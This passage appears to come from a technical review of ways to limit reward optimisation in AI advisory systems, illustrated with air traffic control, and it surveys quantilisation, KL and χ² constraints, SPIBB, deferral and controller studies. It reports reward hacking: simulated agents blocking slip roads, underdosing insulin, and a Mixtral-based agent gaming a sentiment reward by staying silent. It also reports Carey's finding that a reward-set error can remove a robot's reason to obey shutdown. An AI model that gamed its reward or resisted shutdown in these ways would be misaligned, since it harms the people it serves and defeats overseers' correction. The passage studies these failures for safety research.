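Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, quantilisation, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser ranks actions by reward and picks at random from the best few per cent of a reference distribution, such as the actions a human is likely to take.

With q = 0.5 in the example, the quantiliser keeps the best half of the controllers' choices. O ranks first and supplies 10 percentage points of that half, and H supplies the other 40. Doubling these figures so that they total 100% gives O a probability of 20% and H a probability of 80%.

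The quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the operator does. Suppose each action also does some harm c(a), never negative, that the reward leaves out. Then

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a)c(a),

so the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the operator's. If O does 1 unit of hidden harm, perhaps because 6 miles is too little when a pilot is slow to turn, and the other options do none, the controllers average 0.1 units. The quantiliser averages 0.2, exactly the bound of 2, and an assistant that always proposes O averages 1.

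This cap holds however wrong the reward is, but a KL penalty with a fixed weight gives no such guarantee. Suppose controllers choose some option X once in a thousand conflicts, and a programming error gives it 10 points more than H. At b = 1, the KL-penalised assistant multiplies the odds of X against H by exp(10), or about 22,000, and proposes X 96% of the time. The quantiliser with q = 0.5 proposes X at most 0.2% of the time, because it uses the reward only to rank the options.

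Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when such guarantees hold. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the considerations missing from the reward can do harm but add only a limited benefit. If the possible harm is limited but the benefit isn't, either copying or optimising gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only copying gives any guarantee. When the possible harm is unlimited, there is also no guarantee for a policy that sometimes takes an action operators never take, such as a truly new manoeuvre.

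Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than optimisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain copying, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since the best 1% of the 3,835 recorded hopping runs is only 38 runs.

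MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an assistant quantilises each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.5, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under the operator. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes a form of independence between the hidden costs.

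The cap is also strict for an assistant that gives the same advice every time. Always proposing action a can multiply the operator's hidden harm by up to 1/π₀(a), which is 1.4 for H and 10 for O. A fixed proposal stays within a cap of 2 only if operators already choose that action at least half the time. These figures assume the operator accepts every proposal, so an attentive operator could reduce the harm by rejecting some.

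### Limits on the situations reached

A small change in each action can lead to very different situations over time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The designed reward counts the cost of insulin, so the program learns to give slightly less each time. No single dose looks unusual, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

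Their paper defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The designed reward must first be a reasonable stand-in for the true objective, meaning that the two have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the designed reward does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. The definition excludes poor results from a reward that was never related to the objective. An optimised policy can also be imperfect without counting as reward hacking, as long as it does no worse than current practice.

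In one simulation, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic on a motorway. High average speed normally goes with short journey times, so it is a reasonable reward. The optimised cars raised average speed by blocking the slip roads, which let traffic on the motorway flow freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the usual link between speed and journey time did not extend to this behaviour.

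Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. They measure distance with

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the shares under the new policy and the reference policy. This penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. Let g be the gain in designed reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The gain in the true objective, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

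(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

provided that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does.

The example has a single decision, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each option. At b = 1, g is 0.42 and χ² is 0.19, so the bound guarantees an improvement if r is above about 0.27. Always proposing O is a larger departure and requires the developers to trust their reward more, because it raises g to 1.17 but χ² to 9, and the guarantee then requires r to be above 0.92.

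The researchers tested the method on five tasks, three of which appear below. The figures are scores on the true objective, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Designed reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
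| χ² limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True objective as the reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

For glucose, limiting only the actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference policy, while limiting the situations as well achieved most of the possible gain. In traffic, limiting only the actions worked almost as well as limiting both. In the language-model test, the two kinds of limit are the same because each response counts as a single decision.

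These results make all the limits look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each one by its score on the true objective, which developers of a real assistant don't have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and instead train against the worst true objective consistent with an assumed r. Their policies' worst-case scores were better than the original method's, and the policies remained competitive on the true objective. But Liu and colleagues also had to search for a suitable r, and they say there is no principled way to choose the best value.

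Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the original method still reached some situations that the reference policy never reached. The method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and the original researchers had not trained this network enough. Training it more greatly reduced the problem. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, the network detected no unvisited situations, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them.

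### When the reference is only a copy

All these limits measure distance from the operator policy, but developers usually have only a copy learned from records. In the example, suppose a storm blocked H and O in the 20 cases where controllers chose G, and the record doesn't mention storms. The controllers never chose H or O in the storm, but the copy still gives H and O a combined probability of 80% when there is one. Quantilising with q = 0.5 limits the harm only to twice the copy's, whereas the controllers caused none.

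A copy can be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks that predict an average action and a spread around it. The predicted spread shrank almost to nothing away from the demonstrations, where the networks had the least reason for confidence.

The penalty depends strongly on that spread, because it includes the squared difference between the two policies' average actions divided by twice the squared spread. If the copy's average turn is 20 degrees and the assistant's is 30, a spread of 5 degrees makes this term 2, and half a degree makes it 200. With the smaller spread, the assistant has to follow the copy's poor prediction, and training becomes unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty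 grows away from the data. This gave much better results on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

Greater uncertainty also gives the assistant more freedom in unfamiliar situations. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an optimiser can exploit this freedom. The argument starts from a property of KL divergence. Suppose controllers never take a certain action, but the copy gives it a probability of 1%. This error adds only 0.01 to KL(operator‖copy), the measure that behaviour cloning minimises. An assistant that matches the copy exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but its divergence from the controllers, KL(assistant‖operator), is infinite.

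Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the records and gives shorter explanations more weight. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any program that explains how the operators have behaved so far.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until a particular new event happens, and from then on searches for actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
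3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer. If the extra length is n bits, its initial weight is at least 2⁻ⁿ times that of the first.
4. Because the event has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions. No record can therefore count against the second one.
5. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour roughly a 2⁻ⁿ share of its probability. An optimiser can switch to that behaviour at a one-off KL cost of about n bits.

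If the second program is 20 bits longer, its share is about one in a million, and the optimiser can make the behaviour certain with a KL divergence of about 14 units. For an air traffic assistant, the event might be the first day that two particular runways close at the same time. The record does not rule out that controllers would then always choose the shortest legal route.

More data helps very slowly. Some simple events occur for the first time as data accumulates, but the theorem shows that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly. A tighter limit helps more, but it also rules out improvements.

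Because the ideal imitator is impossible to compute, Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation while the original Mixtral wrote the student's, and rewarded the agent more when the student's replies sounded more positive. A fixed penalty for departing from Mixtral was difficult to tune, because either a high-scoring strategy outweighed it or the agent learned nothing. They instead limited the total KL divergence from Mixtral over each conversation to 10 or 20 units.

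The agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL divergence, empty replies were at least as common.

A budget of 10 units is enough for the agent to always do something that Mixtral would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent in this way. When another language model compared the conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral to the agent with a budget of 10 in 85% of cases, and to the agent with a budget of 20 in 89%.

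The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not the ideal imitator that the theorem assumes, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to whether it is the best strategy. The researchers also discarded one of their four runs with a budget of 10 because the agent had earned too little reward. The results still show that an optimiser can push a copy into a simple pattern unlike human behaviour while the KL divergence stays modest. An assistant that chooses among three turns has fewer chances to do this than one that plans a long sequence of instructions, particularly if a controller checks each proposal.

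### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the operator to decide.

Suppose one plausible model of the controllers gives H 70%, O 10% and G 20%, and another gives H 60%, O 0% and G 40%. The imitator gives H 60%, O 0% and G 20%, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If one of the two models is correct, the imitator's probabilities for H, O and G are no higher than the controllers' own. An assistant that stays within a KL limit of this imitator therefore stays within the same limit of the real controllers, and never proposes anything they would never do.

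The imitator queries the operator less often as it learns, and its chance of doing so eventually falls below any fixed level. But the guarantee holds only if the set includes a correct model of the operator. Nobody has found a practical way to compute the full method, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

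Asking for help suits a decision-support assistant better than it suits an automatic controller, because the operator is already there and the assistant can withhold its proposal. But such an assistant would give no advice in unusual situations, when the operator might most want it, and it can't propose a better method that operators never use.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that most earlier research on agents with a mentor dealt only with safety. It proves that an agent that asks for help can earn high reward while avoiding catastrophe, even if the mentor's own performance isn't optimal.

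In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the KL limit. Their agent maximises reward, but it assigns some probability to rewards as low as −L, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. It learns from experience to expect good rewards in familiar situations. In a new situation, it can't rule out a very large loss, and it hands control to a mentor when its expected reward drops to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

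The agent also lets mentors act at random times so that it can learn from them, but less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. If L is large enough, the agent is never the first to bring about any event with a short description. They rely on another ideal learner that no computer can run, and they say experiments will have to show whether the balance between safety and performance is workable.

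The agent also doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones. If no controller has used a safe, shorter manoeuvre, the agent may be unable to use it until a controller does.

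## Departing only where the evidence supports it

A KL penalty is the same for an unusual manoeuvre whether the record contains ten examples of it or ten thousand. Developers can instead have the assistant depart from operators only where the record contains enough evidence of what the alternative leads to, and copy them everywhere else.

### Counting before departing

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, do this by counting. Their method, SPIBB for short, starts from a baseline, which here is the operator policy:

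1. Count how often each action appears in the record for each situation.
2. Compare each count with a threshold, n.
3. If the count is below n, give the action exactly the probability that operators give it.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated reward among those that reached the threshold.

When one decision leads to another, the program repeats step 4 until the policy stops changing, because a better choice later can alter which choice is best now.

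In the invented example with w = 0.5, H scores −3.5, O scores −3 and G scores −5. Suppose the distances vary with the wind and the pilots' reactions, so these scores are averages estimated from the record. The average for O comes from only ten examples. The table shows the results with a threshold of 15.

| Cases in the record | Times H, O and G appear | SPIBB proposes | Variant that may drop rare actions |
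|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35, 5, 10 | H 70%, O 10%, G 20% | H 90%, O 10% |
| 100 | 70, 10, 20 | H 90%, O 10% | H 90%, O 10% |
| 1,000 | 700, 100, 200 | O 100% | O 100% |

With 100 cases, O is below the threshold and keeps its 10%. H and G are above it, so H, the better of the two, gets the other 90%. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, all three options meet the threshold and O gets 100%. O's share jumps from 10% to 100% when its count reaches 15, at about 150 cases.

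The variant in the last column may give a rare action less probability than operators do, but never more. It has no guarantee, although Laroche and colleagues found it better and even safer in most of their tests. In the first row it drops G based on ten examples, which would be a mistake if G was the way round a storm.

The simplest test in "Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" used a grid of 25 squares on which a move went in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, ordinary reinforcement learning from records improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic. The baseline rarely made certain moves, so even large records contained them only once or twice, and training relied on lucky outcomes. The paper's method, SPIBB, follows the baseline for moves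 that appear in the record fewer times than a set threshold. It almost always avoided the catastrophic runs, with slight exceptions when both the threshold and the record were small.

The quality of the baseline matters too. On randomly generated tasks with a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and did best, while SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. Professional controllers are presumably closer to the very good baseline.

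Two traffic pictures are almost never identical, so exact counts would all be 0 or 1. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead counted similar situations, giving less weight to those further from the current one. Ordinary learning made the helicopter fly worse than the baseline. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB improved both the average and the worst 10% of runs. For air traffic, somebody would have to decide what makes two conflicts similar, and too broad a definition would let the assistant depart from controllers based on cases that do not apply.

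### What the guarantee promises

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward falls short of the operators' by no more than

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √(2L/n) − g, with L = (S + 1) ln 2 + ln(SA/δ).

V is the largest possible size of the total reward, γ discounts later rewards, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions and g is the improvement the record appears to show. A higher threshold makes the first term smaller but also leaves fewer places to improve.

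The example has one situation, three actions and one decision, so S = 1, A = 3 and γ = 0. Adding 4 points to every score does not change any choice and makes V equal to 1. At 95% confidence and a threshold of 15, the first term is 3.4 points and the apparent gain is 0.3, so the guarantee only limits the loss to 3.1 points. The guarantee rules nothing out, because the controllers average −3.75 and the worst option scores −5, so no policy could do more than 1.25 points worse than the controllers.

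To guarantee that always proposing O does no worse than the controllers, the threshold would have to be about 312, which would require about 3,100 recorded cases. The requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of situations. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that a computer search can find the threshold for a chosen guarantee, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that developers typically set it by hand. A threshold of 15 is therefore a sensible precaution, but it has not been proven to provide this guarantee.

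The theory also assumes that the baseline policy produced the record. When Laroche and colleagues used records of random moves instead, SPIBB still beat its competitors but was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the record contained 20 runs or fewer.

### A softer limit and an estimated operator

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget, ε. In each situation the assistant may move probability between actions as long as

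Σ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the count. Changing the probability of a rare action uses up more of the budget.

At 95% confidence and with 100 cases, their formula gives margins of about 0.98 for O, 0.69 for G and 0.37 for H. With a budget of 0.3, the best permitted policy proposes H 76% of the time and O 24%. The policy shifts gradually towards O as the number of cases grows. With 1,000 cases it proposes O 76% of the time and H 24%, and from about 1,800 cases it always proposes O.

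One version of the guarantee limits the loss to εV/(1 − γ), or 0.3 points here. It holds if, in every situation, changing only the current decision and then acting as operators do looks at least as good as their usual choice. Without that condition, Nadjahi and colleagues need a further assumption, roughly that an action with plenty of recorded data does not lead to situations with much less. The bound also becomes much looser over long series of decisions.

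Both methods need the operator policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it by dividing the number of times operators took an action by the number of times they faced the situation. This adds

(2R/(1 − γ)) √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N))

to the possible loss, where R is the largest size of a single reward and N is the number of recorded runs. The probability that the guarantee fails also rises by 2δ′. With δ′ = 0.05, the extra loss in the example is 0.65 points for 100 cases and 0.20 for 1,000, and the confidence falls from 95% to 85%.

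Estimating by counting gives a probability of zero to any action that never appears in a given situation, so SPIBB never proposes it there. A neural copy might give that action 1%, which an optimiser could exploit, as Cohen and colleagues warned. If the situation itself never appears in the record, however, the estimate gives every action the same probability. An air traffic assistant should offer no advice in such a situation, much like the imitator that asks for help.

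### What more data cannot correct

All these guarantees concern the designed reward. Suppose the true objective has w = 1 while the designed reward has w = 0.5. The controllers' recorded choices then score −4.5 on the true objective. The assistant trained on 100 cases proposes H 90% of the time and does better, scoring −4.1. The assistant trained on 1,000 cases always proposes O and scores −5. The extra data made the estimates more accurate but the advice worse, because the lack of evidence had limited how far the assistant followed a faulty reward.

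Developers can reduce this risk by protecting several outcomes separately. *SNPL* (2025) chooses the policy with the best estimated result among those that very probably meet a requirement on every protected outcome. If none does, it returns the old policy. Suppose the average closest approach must not fall below the controllers' 8.5 miles. The mixture of H and O passes with 8.7, while always proposing O fails with 6. This method protects only the outcomes that someone has thought to include and that the record contains.

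Missing information causes a similar problem. If controllers chose G in 200 of 1,000 cases because of storms that the record omits, that count is far above any reasonable threshold, so the assistant drops G with confidence. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls such factors hidden confounders, because they influence both the action and its outcome. In Shao's example, air fares and ticket sales both rise in the holidays, so a program could wrongly learn from the records that higher prices increase sales.

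None of the thresholds above tests why something happened, because a count measures only how often it did. One remedy that Shao studies is to find something that affects the outcome only through the choice. For air fares, this could be the price of fuel. In a control room, it might be the duty roster, if controllers differ in their habits and the roster has nothing to do with the weather.

### When inferring aims beats following orders

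An assistant might avoid a faulty reward by learning what the operator wants as they work together. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with a simple model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A human and a robot share a reward, a weighted sum of measurable features, but only the human knows the weights. In each round the human orders an action and the robot decides what to do. An obedient robot always follows the order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under its estimate.

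An advisory assistant cannot override anyone, so the nearest equivalent is a second opinion. The controller enters an instruction, and the assistant either agrees or suggests a different one.

In the model the human makes random mistakes, and worse mistakes are less likely. Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal inferring robot, which averages over all possible weights according to how well they fit the orders, never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does better unless the human always gives the best order. The inferring robot can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward.

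In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots eventually gained more from disobeying an erratic human than from disobeying a consistent one. But they took longer to learn enough about what the human wanted, because erratic orders are poorer evidence of it.

The result reverses when a robot's list of features is incomplete. Such robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots whose lists included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than obedient ones. Developers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

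For example, no non-negative weights on the two distances can justify G's choices, so an assistant given only those distances would object all 20 times, whether or not there was a storm.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for such gaps. The robot obeys for a trial period. For each order, it works out whether weights fitted to that order alone would lead to the ordered action. They nearly always should, because a single order is easy to fit if any weights can explain it. If too many orders fail this check, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this raised the reward of robots whose models lacked features and did not lower the reward of the others.

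In the example, every choice of H or O passes and every choice of G fails, so about 80% of orders pass and the assistant should stop objecting. But ten orders are a short trial, and about one such trial in nine would contain no G. The check also misses gaps that do not produce inexplicable orders. If a storm blocks O and the controller chooses H, the order looks like an ordinary preference for separation.

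The model makes several strong assumptions:

- The human knows the true weights, and the reward is a simple weighted sum.
- Each round is independent of the others.
- The human's mistakes are random departures from the true aims.
- The human gives orders without taking the robot into account.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people do not really err in this way. As with inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant would mistake a shared, outdated habit for a preference. Controllers who get second opinions from the assistant all day may also start choosing instructions it won't question, which would make their choices unreliable as evidence.

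In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey criticised this approach by showing, with the same kind of model, that a programming error in the set of possible rewards can remove the robot's reason to obey even a shutdown command. The safeguard of learning from orders therefore depends on that set of rewards, which is the hardest part of the system to get right. Milli and colleagues themselves recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

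### Leaving the case to the operator

Learning to defer takes a different route. The system either gives its own answer or leaves the case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together, a classifier h that answers and a rejector r that decides who answers. If x describes the case, y is the correct answer and m is the expert's answer, they minimise the average of

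1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system pays for the classifier's mistakes when it answers and for the expert's when it defers.

The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. If the classifier gives its best answer an 80% probability and the expert is right in 90% of such cases, the system defers. Developers can add a penalty for using the expert's time. With a penalty of 0.15, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 for deferring and 0.20 for answering, so the system answers.

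This loss is hard for computers to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer. Training always rewards the system for giving probability to the correct answer, and also to "defer" when the expert was right. In the example, the ideal system gives 0.9/1.9 = 47% to "defer" and 0.8/1.9 = 42% to its best answer, so it correctly defers. This holds when the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that, with a restricted class of models, the method can miss a perfect solution even when the class contains one.

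Unlike imitation, learning to defer uses the expert's answers to estimate when the expert is right. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and later tests rule it out, behaviour cloning learns to output "pneumonia". A deferral system learns to output "no pneumonia", and also that this doctor is less reliable in such cases. It only has to predict whether the doctor would be right, not what the doctor would say, and the doctor can be right because of information the system lacks.

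That requires a correct answer, and conflicts between aircraft seldom have one. Suppose developers counted the option with the highest designed reward as correct. At w = 0.5 this is O, so controllers would be counted as right in 10 cases out of 100, and a fully trained system would handle all these conflicts itself and answer O. If the reward were faulty, the system would exclude controllers from the very decisions where they disagree with it.

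Where correct answers exist, simulations support deferral, including when the expert gets tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but 72% late in the morning. The paper's system estimates the expert's current reliability and decides more cases itself when that reliability drops.

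The system was tested on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy followed an exaggerated fatigue curve. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a system that ignored fatigue. A second test used everyday photographs and replayed three real people's answers. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be chance. The system has not been tested with working clinicians. It receives the expert's results only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

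*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) reports that sharing cases this way beat both the program alone and the person alone on a benchmark in which human accuracy varies with workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when reviewers have limited capacity, the downside of deferring a case to them also depends on how busy they already are. In air traffic control, difficult conflicts tend to arise when the controller has the least time to handle them.

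*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments with real people and found only 3 that divided the work between person and program in advance. In one, on classifying images, the combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the program alone. In another, people who wrote summaries alone did slightly better than people who edited a program's drafts.

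A team's overall accuracy also doesn't show how much deferring contributed. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) recommend running the program on the deferred cases as well and comparing its answers with the person's. If that is impossible, evaluators can compare cases just on either side of the cut-off for deferring. If the program is right 80% of the time just below it and the person 88% just above it, deferring adds about 8 points for cases near the cut-off, though it may add more or less elsewhere.

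Deferral assumes that the program can take over the cases it keeps, which an assistant that only advises cannot do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The study concludes that, unless such errors can be corrected, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

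## How operators respond to advice unlike their own

Two European projects measured how air traffic controllers respond to proposals that differ from their own habits. The unfamiliar proposals came from colleagues in MUFASA, while some of those in the later project, MAHALO, came from a program that optimised a reward.

### Replays of a controller's own solutions

The MUFASA researchers tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so they faked one with recordings. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports early results, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives a full account.

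Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first resolved conflicts on a simulator without advice. Each two-minute run contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The researchers reused four basic traffic situations, rotating the map and renaming the exit points to hide the repeats.

In the fourth week, the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. In half of the runs, it replayed the controller's own solution. In the other half, it showed a colleague's solution to the same conflict, which was safe but involved a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

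| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standardised rating, average 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. Both kinds of advice came from working controllers, so neither was designed to be better. The experiment therefore measures the effect of unfamiliarity alone, which lowered acceptance by about 18 percentage points. It doesn't show how controllers respond to advice that improves on their own solution.

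The amount of traffic mattered about as much as familiarity. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. They rated colleagues' solutions about average in heavy traffic (−0.01) but well below average in light traffic (−0.46). Westin suspects that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect time pressure rather than good advice.

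Controllers took 6.9 seconds to reject a proposal and 4.7 seconds to accept one. They took longest, 7.2 seconds, to reject a colleague's solution that differed from their own, although Westin had expected them to dismiss very different proposals quickly.

The researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for a solution they preferred. These instructions may have lowered acceptance overall, but they should not have affected the comparison because they applied equally to both kinds of advice.

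### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected a quarter of the replays. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. The controllers might be inconsistent, they might distrust machines, or the display might not have made the advice clear enough.

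Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation. The repeated-conflict tests described earlier showed that controllers often vary the details of a solution, so a replay can look wrong to the same person on another day. The researchers also suspect that they defined a matching solution incorrectly. MUFASA's definition was based on the aircraft, the type of instruction and the direction, but some controllers may care mainly about which aircraft passes behind.

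To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some proposals came from a human controller and others from automation, although the proposals were the same in both cases. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, so the experiment could not show whether the supposed source affected acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human proposals as slightly safer and more like their own.

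Two participants also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Acceptance in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody, is therefore an imperfect measure of what controllers think of the advice.

In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), nine trainees used two versions of a diagram that marks headings leading to a conflict. One version covered the aircraft's current speed and the other covered all its possible speeds. The trainees found the fuller version easier to understand, but it did not change how much advice they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that was not significant.

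### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO compared operators' own habits with advice from a designed reward. Westin and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, excluded two whose records contained errors, and analysed data from the other 32. The 18 controllers in Italy averaged 21 years' experience and the 14 in Sweden averaged nearly 17, compared with two and a half years in MUFASA.

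In the first session, each controller resolved 36 conflicts without advice, facing each of six situations six times. The same controllers returned four to six weeks later to supervise a program that handled routine work and proposed a turn when it found a conflict. The researchers reused two of the original situations. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in situation A and at 134 degrees in situation B.

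Each controller met each situation nine times, once for every combination of advice model (personal, group or optimised) and level of display detail (three in all). Each controller's responses could therefore be compared with their own responses under the other conditions.

The researchers built the three models in different ways:

- **The group model** was an image-recognition network like the one van Rooijen and colleagues used. It learned to match pictures of conflicts with turns in steps of about 5 degrees. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions, and the Swedish version from 1,296 solutions collected in both countries.
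- **The personal models** were supposed to use the same kind of network, but there was too little data from each person for it to learn reliably. The researchers instead examined each controller's six solutions to a conflict, looked for a pattern and constructed the advice from it by hand.
- **The optimised model** used reinforcement learning to adjust an existing rule-based algorithm. It chose how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to act. Its reward favoured avoiding losses of separation and keeping the detour short.

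The personal advice was therefore the researchers' best guess at each controller's style, often based on inconsistent solutions.

The optimised advice also differed between the two countries, because the researchers had given the program different settings to choose from.

| Optimised advice | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Intended closest point of approach, situation A | 6.6 nautical miles | 10.7 nautical miles |
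| Intended closest point of approach, situation B | 7.7 nautical miles | 10.5 nautical miles |
| Time of the proposal | About 20 seconds into the run | 96 to 114 seconds into the run |

The optimised advice came earlier and left less room than most of the personal advice in Italy, but came later and left more room in Sweden. Both versions were "optimal" for the stated aims, so readers can infer little from that word about what the controllers saw.

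### Conflicting results

After responding to each proposal, controllers rated how much they agreed with it. The researchers also measured the difference between the separation the controllers achieved and the one the assistant had proposed.

| Simulation | Agreement | Average change to the proposed separation (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
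| Italy, B | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group above optimised | Significantly larger for optimised than for the others |

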